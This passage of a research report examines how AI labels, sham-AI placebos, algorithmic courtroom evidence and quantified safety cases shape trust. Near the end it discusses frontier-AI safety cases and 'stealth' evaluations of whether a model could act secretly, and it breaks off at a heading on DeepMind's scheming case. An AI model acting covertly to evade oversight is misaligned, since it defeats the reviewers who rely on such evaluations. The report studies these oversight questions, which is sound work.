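| Mouse | 5.6 on a 7-point scale | 3.6 | 8.2% errors | 9.0% errors |

In all three studies, people expected to do better with the AI, but their actual results were almost the same with and without it. With the AI, they expected to solve about three more puzzles (d = 0.32) and get 12 more letters correct (d = 0.53). The letter figure averages the estimates they gave before and after the task.

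In the puzzle task, the sham AI did not make participants overconfident. They predicted their score with the AI almost exactly, but expected to score worse without it than they did. In the letter task, participants underestimated their scores in both conditions. Participants in these experiments wrongly believed that the AI made a difference, and being told they would have no help may have contributed to that belief as much as being promised help.

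Any effect on performance was small. Kloft and colleagues found that people responded about 7 milliseconds faster with the sham AI (d = 0.12) and were slightly more accurate. Kosch and von Felten found no significant difference, although a study of 28 people could easily miss a small one. Von Felten's students did not rate the "AI" mouse as significantly easier to use, but in interviews they called it "smoother" and "faster". None suspected a deception.

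More impressive descriptions of a sham system did not raise expectations more. Von Felten and colleagues also tested a version with a fake sensor that supposedly measured heart rate and perspiration, and it did not raise expectations any further. In Kosch's other experiment, 255 people each received one of three descriptions. Those told that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers expected to do better than those told that nothing would adapt. Those told about the webcam AI did not expect to do significantly better.

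### Warnings that the AI makes things worse

Kloft and colleagues also tested whether a negative description would remove participants' high expectations. They told about half the participants that the system had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress, and the rest that it was unreliable, had "decreased task performance" and had raised stress. Both groups expected to do better with the AI, and the description made no clear difference to how much improvement they expected.

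One explanation is that some people did not take in the warning. In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description, and 46 of them had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The others expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI than without it, while those who had to pass the check expected about three more, which was not distinguishable from zero. Even so, those who had to pass the check remained mildly optimistic on the more general questions. They rated their expected speed with the AI at 61 on a scale where 50 meant no difference, compared with 70 in the other group.

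A warning can therefore lower expectations if people understand it, but may not remove them. Many participants explained their optimism by saying that AI is generally useful or that an assistant is bound to help. An overseer who skims a tool's list of known failures might rely on the same general impression, though nobody has tested this with overseers.

### Riskier choices and a smaller replication

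Higher expectations matter more if they change what people do. *The placebo effect of human augmentation* (Villa, Kosch and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 30 people playing a card game. Players briefly saw the cards face up before the computer turned them over and shuffled them. Some cards won points and others lost points, so each extra card a player turned over was a risk. Players wore a headset that never played any sound, but the researchers told them in one condition that it was playing an inaudible sound that improved thinking, and in the other that it was off.

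People took more risks when they thought the headset was on, but this increase depended on how much they expected it to help. The researchers did not assign those expectations at random, so people who expected more may have differed in other ways. The game was also rigged so that players almost never turned over a losing card, according to *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*, a summary from the Finnish research institute HIIT. The rigging can't by itself explain why players took more risks with the headset "on", because it was the same in both conditions, but it gave them apparent evidence that the device worked.

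A later paper, *Whose mind is it anyway?* (Villa, Barth and colleagues, 2025), analysed brain recordings from 27 people playing this game and found that their brain activity differed when they believed an AI was helping. It did not retest whether they took more risks, so the evidence for that result is still one small experiment.

The placebo effect of a technology can shrink a lot in a larger and more representative sample. In 2018, *The Illusion of Control* reported that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, retested this with 762 Americans from a random sample of households. They presented a slider as changing the popularity of the posts in a Twitter feed, but it actually shuffled them. The slider raised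 satisfaction only slightly, far less than in the original study, and a follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect. The researchers did not describe the slider as AI, so this is not a failed replication of the AI studies, but it is a reason to be cautious about them.

### Machines that seemed to read minds

Some researchers have used stage magic to make a sham machine appear to work. For *Empirical neuroenchantment*, Ali, Lifshitz and Raz (2014) built a mock brain scanner from discarded medical parts and an old salon hair dryer. They told 58 undergraduates that it could read thoughts. Each student chose a two-digit number, a three-digit number, a colour and a country, wrote them down and hid the paper in a pocket. The experimenter learned the choices using a magician's technique, and the computer displayed them after the "scan".

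Afterwards, 76% of the students rated the procedure's believability at 4 or more on a scale from 0 to 6. The sample included 26 students from an advanced course on the strengths and limits of brain imaging. Amir Raz, who taught the course, had repeatedly told them that scanners could not read minds and had tested them on this in the final exam. He had also told them about his past as a magician and demonstrated mind-reading tricks in class. About 65% of these students still believed in the scanner, compared with about 84% of the others (calculated from the overall figure).

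The experiment had no comparison group that saw the same trick without a scanner. Students might have been just as ready to believe a psychologist who claimed to read thoughts from facial expressions. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the influence of the brain technology from that of meeting experts in a laboratory. The experiments on brain images, by contrast, changed only the picture.

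In *Emulating Future Neurotechnology Using Magic*, Olson, Cyr and colleagues (2022) used magic techniques to convince 59 people that a machine could infer their preferences and detect their errors. The machine then gave each person randomly chosen positive or negative feedback about their brain's supposed attitude to charity. Around 80% offered reasons why the feedback was true of them, and their stated attitudes moved in the direction of the feedback, but the amount they donated did not change.

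Since the feedback was random, the shift shows that people accepted output that contained no information about their attitudes. But they received this feedback after the machine had seemed accurate on other questions. The experiment also can't show whether people would have accepted the same feedback from a questionnaire or a therapist.

### Invented predictions

*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) compared AI with other supposed sources of predictions. Its 238 participants filled in sham astrology and personality assessments and played a simulated investment game. They then rated invented predictions about their own investing behaviour that were attributed to AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half received favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones.

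People generally found the AI predictions convincing. In the statistical model's reference group, women with a bachelor's degree who received favourable predictions, the AI predictions had an estimated validity rating of 5.10 out of 7. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower. Personality psychology scored 0.07 points higher, but that difference was not significant. Whether a prediction was favourable affected its rating more than its source did, with unfavourable predictions scoring 1.19 points lower than favourable ones.

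Belief in the AI predictions varied with some traits. The table shows roughly how much the validity rating differed for a person one standard deviation above average on each trait, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Trait | Change in rating (7-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Belief in the paranormal | +0.4 |
| Positive attitude to AI | +0.3 |
| Interest in investing behaviour | +0.3 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.2 |
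| Age | −0.2 |

Neither familiarity with the sources nor an analytical thinking style made a significant difference. Similarly, reasoning ability did little to keep students in Fernandez-Duque's study from being swayed by irrelevant neuroscience.

People who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones, even after the researchers controlled for these traits. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that belief in AI can resemble superstition. A more mundane explanation is that some people rate everything highly, which would produce the same correlation. Believing the AI predictions was also more reasonable than believing the astrological ones, because participants had just played a game that an AI could, in principle, have analysed.

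### Was the trust reasonable?

The main objection to all these studies is that participants had good reasons for some of their trust. A university researcher told them that the system existed, and researchers usually tell the truth about their equipment, so the participants' belief could be warranted even though it was false. Ali and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that people are not necessarily naive to defer to specialists, especially after seeing a system work.

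The demonstration in their study was strong evidence against luck, since someone guessing at random would name both numbers correctly only about once in 81,000 attempts. But a magic trick would produce the right answers as reliably as a working scanner, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is about 1, and the students' conclusion should have depended on which was more plausible beforehand. For most students, a new scanner in a university laboratory may well have seemed more likely than a deception. Raz's students had much better reasons to suspect a trick, though they could have supposed that new technology had made what he taught them out of date.

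Participants given Kloft's negative description were told that the system had made earlier users perform worse, yet they still expected it to help. That expectation is harder to defend as trust in the researchers. Past experience of useful AI is some reason for optimism, but a specific report that this system lowers performance should usually count for more. The mild optimism that remained among people who had passed the comprehension check is probably the clearest sign of unwarranted credibility in the placebo studies. It is not conclusive, since participants may have assumed that nobody would build an AI to make a task harder.

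None of these experiments shows that the word "AI" was responsible. To test that, researchers would have to make the same promise about an AI, ordinary software and a human assistant, all fictitious. Kloft and colleagues suggest a comparison with a sham human operator. The limited evidence available doesn't suggest that AI has a special effect. A simple rule about mistakes raised expectations in Kosch's experiment, and personality psychology was as convincing as AI in Lee's.

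An overseer usually has less reason for trust than these participants did, because the person describing an AI tool is often selling it. A successful demonstration on examples the vendor chose has the same weakness as the mind-reading trick if a tool that doesn't work could also have passed it.

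## Machine-generated evidence in court

Lawyers present the evidence that helps their side, so a judge first decides which evidence is sound enough for the jury to see. The jurors then decide how much of it to believe. Researchers have studied how mock jurors respond to algorithmic evidence and how judges respond to computed risk scores. US rule-makers have drafted a rule that would require judges to screen some AI output before a jury sees it.

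### A bullet-matching algorithm before mock jurors

Firearms examiners compare bullets through a microscope and judge by eye whether the same gun fired them. In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and Vanderplas (2024) tested how potential jurors react when an algorithm makes the comparison too. The algorithm scans the scratches a gun barrel leaves on a bullet and uses a machine-learning method called a random forest to produce a match score between 0 and 1.

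The researchers analysed responses from 569 Americans, who read testimony online about an attempted robbery. The only evidence against the defendant, Richard Cole, was a comparison between his gun and a bullet from the scene. Each person read one of twelve versions, chosen at random. Depending on the version, the examiner concluded that the gun had fired the bullet, that it had not, or that the comparison was inconclusive. Half the versions added the algorithm's result, which always agreed with the examiner, and testimony from an expert who had helped develop the algorithm. Half of the twelve versions included images, such as photographs of bullets and charts of the match scores.

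Neither the algorithm nor the images made a detectable difference to how credible, reliable or scientific people found the evidence. The result for images resembles earlier findings on brain scans shown to mock jurors. However, the ratings were so close to the maximum that small differences would have been hard to see. On seven-point scales, 94% of participants chose one of the top two ratings for the examiner's credibility, and 89% did so for the reliability of the examiner's comparison. Rogers and Vanderplas suggest that future studies include tougher cross-examination and information about examiners' error rates, which should lower the baseline ratings.

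The scales did detect one difference. When asked about firearm evidence in general, 47% of people who had read about a match called it extremely reliable, compared with 29% of those who had read about an inconclusive result. An effect of the algorithm that large would probably have shown up too. The lower rating after an inconclusive result is also questionable, because an examiner who admits that a comparison is unclear may be more careful than one who always reaches a conclusion.

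Participants also estimated the probability that the gun was used in the crime and that Cole was guilty. These estimates depended heavily on the examiner's conclusion, and adding the algorithm made little difference. Rogers and Vanderplas had worried that jurors might mistake a match score of 0.34 for a 34% chance that the gun was used, but the estimates showed no sign of this. Of those who read about a match, 62% would have convicted Cole, compared with 7% after an inconclusive result and 5% when the examiner ruled the gun out.

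Of the 259 people who read about both methods, 38% said they understood everything about the examiner's comparison, while 25% said the same about the algorithm.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of a machine-learning label, because the versions with the algorithm also included a second expert and a second result that agreed with the first. Jurors had good reason to become somewhat more confident, so a rise in belief could have been justified. Their belief did not rise, which may mean that they gave the algorithm too little weight.

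AI can also damage a witness's credibility in a real trial. In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported on a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help create his report. One case can't show how much of the damage came from the name "ChatGPT" and how much from the quality of the work.

### The method, the technology and the witness

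In *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016), Koehler and colleagues varied three features of forensic testimony: whether anyone had scientifically tested the method, how sophisticated the technology was, and the examiner's background and experience. They ran an online experiment and then a more realistic jury simulation with jurors or adults eligible to serve.

The examiner's background strongly and consistently affected how much weight jurors gave the evidence, but the sophistication of the technology had no effect. Scientific testing made some difference online but none in the realistic simulation.

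This order of importance is worrying because testing is the most direct way to learn how often a method gives the wrong answer, while an examiner can have decades of experience with a method that doesn't work. Experience is still some evidence of skill, so jurors were not wrong to consider it, but Koehler and colleagues were concerned that it might have undue influence. Their results give little reason to expect advanced technology to impress jurors by itself, although the study predates current AI systems.

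Jurors may also have trouble using a program's output when it is a likelihood ratio. Rogers and Vanderplas describe a 2018 study by Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich that used results from FRStat, a program that calculates how strongly a fingerprint comparison supports a match. Jurors' estimates of how likely it was that the defendant had left the prints did not differ significantly whether the program reported a ratio of 10 or 100,000.

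Those numbers can justify very different conclusions. If the other evidence leaves one chance in a thousand that the defendant left the print, a likelihood ratio of 10 raises that chance to about 1%, while a ratio of 100,000 raises it to about 99%. But if jurors already thought the chance was 95%, both ratios would bring them close to certainty, and their similar answers would be reasonable. The result suggests that jurors may not distinguish strong statistical evidence from weak, but it doesn't prove it.

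### Judges and risk scores

Many US judges receive a computed estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. These judges are especially relevant here because they are professional overseers making real decisions. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on how judges use these estimates and found no sign that judges rely on them too much.

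The strongest study is the first randomized field trial of such a tool, with a sample of 1,891. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which calculates a score from nine factors. Judges who received the PSA's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their error rates, both for wrongly predicting reoffending and for failing to predict it, did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool.

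The 70% figure overstates the tool's influence because it includes cases in which the judge would have made the same decision anyway. Other studies have also found that judges often override risk scores. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time, whereas we would expect it to grow if judges were learning to defer to the tool.

A judge may override a score but still believe it. When passing sentence, for example, a judge may accept that someone is unlikely to reoffend but still consider prison a just punishment. Judges also defer to some sources more than others. An older study in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review found that judges setting bail relied almost entirely on prosecutors' recommendations, although they claimed to weigh many factors.

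Judges had good reason not to follow the scores blindly. Researchers often measure such tools by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend than to one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. A systematic review of six pretrial tools found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. One analysis found that the PSA's recommendations produced more errors about reoffending than judges made on their own.

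Deferring more to a better tool might be justified. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and estimated in a simulation that following it could reduce pretrial crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning tool in use for these decisions, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most current tools use older statistical methods, so judges' responses to them may not predict how overseers will respond to a system described as AI.

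Whether judges override the right recommendations matters more than how often they override them. A study of 62 judges found that some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges seemed to know which extra information was useful, and they were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

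### What Rule 707 would require

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that offers expert testimony to show that it will help the jury, is based on enough facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. This rule already covers experts who use AI. But according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the rules, the rule doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies. For example, the person presenting a facial-recognition match might have just pressed a button, without knowing how the program works.

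The version of proposed Rule 707 published in 2025 would close this gap by requiring machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's standard whenever the same conclusion from a witness would have to. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The law firm Proskauer cites the committee's example of a patient who offers an AI diagnostic report in court to show that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

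The committee worries that the unreliability of an AI system could be "buried in the program and difficult to detect". Lawyers can't cross-examine a program about weak points in an analysis as they can a human expert. In its December 2025 report, the committee therefore suggested that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable or unreliable just because a machine produced it. Such an instruction addresses both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion.

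Rogers and Vanderplas's null result is a weak argument against Rule 707. Their jurors heard from both an examiner and an expert on the algorithm, whereas the rule covers output offered without an expert. The main case for the rule also doesn't depend on jurors being biased. A juror who treated machines and people alike would still trust a faulty program too much if nobody revealed how often it was wrong.

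Courts have already rejected expert evidence for this kind of reason. The committee's May 2026 agenda book describes *Matter of Weber*, a New York dispute over a trust. An expert had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot, to check his calculation of damages, but he couldn't remember what he had asked it or explain how it worked. When the court entered the same prompt into Copilot more than once, it got a different figure each time. The court found the expert's calculations untrustworthy. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, argues that if an expert must show that an AI tool is reliable, a party that submits the tool's output directly should have to do the same.

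The December draft also covered systems that nobody can explain. Judges would usually exclude their output, but could admit it if a party presented validation studies showing a low error rate. This exception is sensible because a measured error rate is a better guide to how much to believe a result than a plausible account of how the system reached it.

### Objections to the rule

Most commenters on the published draft thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in WLF (2026) that a computer printout would qualify if judges read the term literally. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, objected that the rule could impose a demanding test on routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. In AAJ (2026), it also questioned the exemption for simple instruments. The committee had listed a mercury thermometer as an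 example, but a thermometer is not obviously a machine. A Google Maps search falls somewhere between a thermometer and an AI diagnosis.

The committee had tentatively rejected limiting the rule to "machine learning" because it thought the term's meaning would keep changing and that complex software should face the same test whether or not it used machine learning. That reasoning is sound, since a program's error rate matters more than the name of its method, but it makes it harder to define which software the rule covers.

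The Justice Department objected that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative future need. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to replace experts with machines. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, responded that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Proskauer also reports concerns that a party might need an expensive specialist to show that a complex system is reliable. This would be hardest on people with little money, although a poor defendant would benefit when the prosecution had to meet the same requirement.

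### From publication to delay

The committee recommended publishing the rule at its meeting on 2 May 2025, as its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) records. The vote was 8 to 1, with the Justice Department dissenting. The Standing Committee, which supervises the process, agreed in June, and the public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The committee received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings.

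On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It preferred a redraft that replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and required advance notice to the other side. The redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but would let judges accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. That definition could still include a simple risk calculator, so the new term may not settle which systems the rule would cover.

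The Standing Committee took no action on the rule at its 3 and 4 June meeting and left it for further study, alongside the separate problem of deepfakes. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the evidence committee met again in Boston on 15 October, beginning with a panel on deepfakes. The issue with deepfakes is whether a recording is genuine, while Rule 707 concerns whether acknowledged AI output is reliable. That autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. By contrast, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee had drafted rules on both AI-generated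 evidence and deepfakes and expected to release the text in November.

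## Reviewing safety cases

Unlike a court, where each side can challenge the other's evidence, a safety reviewer often has only the account written by the organisation that wants approval. In many industries that account is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace the idea to a British committee that found in the 1970s that detailed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking. Regulators now use safety cases for oil rigs, railways, weapons and some medical devices, and AI developers have started to write them too.

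A safety case for the chemical plant might begin with the claim that its control system is safe at full load. Smaller claims would support this main claim, for example that engineers have identified every way heavy load could cause a failure and that the system can handle each of them. Test reports and other evidence support the smaller claims. The argument explains why the evidence supports the smaller claims, and why those claims together support the main one. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine one of these steps.

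Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, split the step from evidence to claim in two. The first step goes from the evidence to a "measured" claim about what a test found, for example that the plant's valves closed within two seconds in 500 simulated surges. The second goes from that claim to a "useful" claim about what the result means for safety, for example that the valves will close in time during a real surge. This second step requires further reasons, such as evidence that the simulated surges resemble real ones.

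Technical framing can enter a safety case in at least three ways. The writers can put the argument in formal notation, attach a number to their confidence, or give an evaluation a name that suggests a more useful claim than its measurements established. None of the studies described below tested safety reviewers on the same case with and without one of these features, so we can only infer how the features affect them. The closest evidence is Eriksson's finding that a meaningless equation raised some experienced readers' ratings of research.

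### Diagrams and formal logic

Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that links boxed claims to their evidence. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation influences the structure of the argument. Hobbs later summarised the result as "some evidence" that using GSN leads to confirmation bias. A GSN writer sets out to find an argument that the system is safe, and the basic notation has few ways to record doubts. This effect is on the people who write safety cases, so a reviewer could receive a one-sided case without being impressed by the diagram.

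Hobbs's summary comes from *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), which describes how the software company BlackBerry QNX changed how it prepared safety cases. Between 2010 and 2016, the company prepared six cases for its operating system, and all of them satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, its engineers instead listed reasons why the system might be unsafe and tried to eliminate each one. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed.

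One problem concerned an automated check that programmers had to run on every code change. Programmers had always said yes when asked whether they published the results. But when asked to think of an occasion when they hadn't, some said that people did not always republish the results after revising a change. The company had no comparison group, and engineers examining a product for the seventh time might have found new problems with any method. Still, the example shows that auditors can approve a well-presented case that leaves out known concerns.

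Some researchers want to write safety arguments in symbolic logic so that a computer can check them. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed formalising all or part of such arguments and found that none offered substantial evidence of a benefit. He finds the proposals unsurprising because most computer scientists associate formality with rigour.

A computer checks only the form of an argument, so it can miss errors in meaning. Graydon gives the example of a program that takes the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, and concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. A person sees at once that "bank" has two meanings. Most mistakes in real safety cases may also be ones that a check of form would miss. An earlier review of three safety arguments found 45 fallacies, including 16 uses of the wrong reasons and 10 misuses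 of language, and Graydon notes that none of the types it found was strictly a fault of form.

Formal notation could also mislead reviewers directly. The names of symbols mean nothing to a computer, but a writer can choose names that suggest more to a human reader than the evidence supports. Managers and mechanical engineers may not be able to read the logic. Graydon proposed experiments to measure how quickly and how well different readers understand formal and informal versions of the same argument. To detect unwarranted credibility as well as measure comprehension, researchers would also need to ask readers how convincing they found each version.

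John Rushby, a computer scientist whose proposals Graydon surveyed, argues that formal logic can save reviewers' time. If a computer checks the logic, experts can concentrate on the parts that need judgment. They can also remove an assumption and see whether the conclusion still follows. Rushby reported that logic-checking tools had found subtle flaws in his own proofs, and Graydon credits him with acknowledging that any benefit for safety cases still had to be tested. This is a good argument for using the tools, but a reviewer who reads that a computer has "verified" a safety case still needs to know that the computer checked the reasoning and did not inspect the plant.

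*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues, by contrast, that better practice does not require new notations or tools. It warns that organisations which treat a safety case as paperwork are likely to write it after the system is finished, when confirmation bias can shape the argument.

### What five claims at 95% add up to

Numbers may seem to offer a more direct way to express doubt. Suppose the plant's safety case depends on five claims, all of which must be true, and the assessors are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, so that the truth of one says nothing about the others, the assessors can multiply:

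confidence in all five = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77, or 77%

If they don't know how the claims are related, they can be sure only of a minimum, known as the Fréchet lower bound. For n claims it is the sum of the individual confidences minus (n − 1):

confidence in all five ≥ (5 × 0.95) − 4 = 0.75, or 75%

To see why, suppose there are 100 equally likely situations and each claim is false in five of them. In the worst case, the claims are false in different situations, so at least one is false in 25 and all five are true in the other 75. In the best case, they are all false in the same five situations, so all five are true in 95. The assessors' figures are therefore compatible with anything from 75% to 95%, and the 77% figure assumes that the claims are independent, which a reader may never be told. The plant could also be safe even if one of the claims were false, so these figures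 describe confidence in the argument, not the probability that the plant is safe.

Claims that share a weakness tend to fail together, which usually makes the joint figure higher than 77%. But a single discovery can also undermine several of them at once. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) gives an example involving a train control system. One person had approved almost all of the verification reports, including a 29-page report in under three hours. Casting doubt on everything this person had approved reduced the calculated confidence in the top claim by 67.68%. The usual diagram would not have shown the connection, because the reports were on different branches.

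The two decimal places in that result illustrate a problem that Hobbs and colleagues themselves describe. Software can turn rough guesses such as "about 80%" and "about 70%" into a total with many digits, which looks more exact than the guesses were. To address this, they treat the inputs as starting points and look at how much the total changes, which is a more reasonable use of such numbers.

Multiplying also makes high confidence very hard to reach. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied part of an argument that an AI system would not add unacceptable cyber risk. That part had only seven components, but 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% in each. The result was almost the same whether they multiplied or used the lower bound. They doubted that anyone could justify such high figures, especially for judgments about the future.

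Barrett, Fox and colleagues proposed estimating the probabilities of the individual components with a version of the Delphi method, a structured way to combine expert opinions, using language models as the experts. They argue that this makes the estimates more reproducible and potentially more transparent. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reported "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable. A reviewer who sees such an estimate also has to judge a number and an AI source at the same time, and it is unclear from the experiments on source labels whether this would make the reviewer trust the estimate more or less.

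### The same numbers, combined differently

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both multiplication and the lower bound, but no longer do so for general use. Both give lower and lower totals as an argument grows, largely regardless of how good the argument is. In their new method, they consider why an argument has several claims. Sometimes all the claims are needed, and sometimes they are separate reasons to believe the same thing.

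In one of the paper's examples, assessors want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that should never run but might do so after a fault. Testing makes them 95% confident, and an automated analysis of the code makes them 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same two numbers under different assumptions.

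| Role of the two claims | If independent | If their dependence is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Both must be true | 85.5% | At least 85% |
| Each is separate support for one conclusion | 99.5% | At least 95% |

A reader who sees only the total can't tell which calculation produced it. Even experts can combine the numbers in odd ways. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose the assessors are only 90% confident that testing and analysis are diverse and independent enough. They multiply 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%, less than the 95% from testing alone. They take this to show that diversity adds little when its conditions are doubtful. But if only independence is in doubt, their own lower bound for dependent evidence would still give at least 95%.

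### How a total hides a weak claim

Five claims held at 95% confidence give about 77% when their confidence levels are multiplied, and so do four claims at 99% and one at 80%. A reviewer should still treat the two cases differently. In the second, most of the doubt comes from the claim at 80%, so the reviewer should examine that claim first.

Methods that average scores can hide a claim with much weaker support than the others. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found examples where nine of the methods gave implausible results. In one example, the argument covered 21 hazards. With good evidence for all of them, one method rated the support for the overall safety claim at 0.801 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that scored 0.05. The overall rating fell to 0.765, and the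 method still judged the argument acceptable.

The analysts then counted 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard. Neither the system nor the evidence had changed, but the rating fell to 0.079 and the method rejected the argument. The earlier rating had therefore been high mainly because they had divided the safe part of the system into many hazards.

Another method calculated confidence that a system was safe from evidence that engineers had eliminated the listed hazards and from confidence that the list was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Someone who thought the list was almost certainly incomplete would be unlikely to feel 86% sure that the system was safe.

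Graydon and Holloway warn about the "seductive appearance of computational rigor", a concern similar to Weisberg's about neuroscience. Readers might trust a calculated figure more than a verbal judgment, even when there is equally little evidence that either is accurate. Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples show that the figures can be wrong, but not that reviewers believe them too readily.

The research they surveyed doesn't settle that question either. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated short arguments on a five-point scale. When students rated the same conclusion twice, their answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of argument. The formula's ratings differed from the students' by a similar 0.66 to 1.10 points. The formula therefore predicted the students' judgments about as well as could be expected, but the researchers had used the same data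 to set it up, and the students' judgments may be wrong. In a separate survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that another method would make assessments of evidence more accurate, but they had just watched a presentation about it and may have wanted to please the researchers.

People who work on real safety cases may not be easily impressed by numbers. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners, who preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. The barriers they described included extra work, subjectivity and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted. This is some reason to think a calculated total could make experienced reviewers more sceptical, as the AI label did for Gaube's radiologists. But interviews record what people say about numbers in general, and someone who distrusts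 numbers might still be swayed by a particular one.

### The reply from Bloomfield and Rushby

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that careless use of numbers is dangerous. They cite the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when managers relied on quantitative risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. But words can mislead too. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways.

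Their main reply to Graydon and Holloway is that assessors should calculate confidence last. In their framework, Assurance 2.0, assessors look for defeaters and check that the argument is logically sound before assigning probabilities. An argument with one very weak claim among twenty would fail these earlier checks, so nobody would calculate a total for it. In the example with the incomplete list of hazards, their method also multiplies by confidence in the list. If that confidence were 0.1%, the method would give about 0.09% confidence in safety, instead of the 86.4% that Graydon and Holloway criticised.

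Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about the number of claims. Averaging two claims at 95% and 50% gives 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because an argument should divide naturally and each smaller claim would have less evidence behind it. That objection holds for a test campaign split into ten parts. But a writer who wants a high average has a reason to split the strong parts of an argument into many claims, and a reviewer may not know how else the argument could have been divided.

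The reply answers most of the specific counterexamples if assessors do the earlier checks well. However, Graydon and Holloway also wanted evidence that typical analysts would produce trustworthy results, which a better formula can't provide. An overseer who receives only a total of 90% can't tell whether the search for defeaters was thorough or superficial, which is the information Bloomfield and Rushby consider most important.

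This problem could be worst for executives who decide whether to release an AI system. Barrett, Fox and colleagues note that these executives may have limited technical background, and recommend showing them confidence visually where possible. A picture that identified the weakest claims would help more than one that showed only overall confidence.

### When an evaluation's name says too much

The name of an evaluation can hide a weak step even when no calculation is involved. Graydon and Holloway describe a method for rating the trustworthiness of a hazard log, the record of dangers that engineers have identified. The rating depends partly on whether a different person verified the log and whether there is information about the competence of the staff. If an employer carefully documented that two engineers were incompetent, the log could still receive a very high rating for trustworthiness,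 because the criteria measure how complete the records are.

Many of the abilities that worry AI developers are hard to measure directly, so researchers give a model related tasks and name the set of tasks after the ability. A poor score on a "stealth" evaluation shows that the model did badly on those tasks under the test conditions. Developers need a further argument to show that the model could not act secretly in real use, where it might have different tools or more information. A reviewer who reads only that the model "failed the stealth evaluation" may not notice if this argument is missing.

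### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

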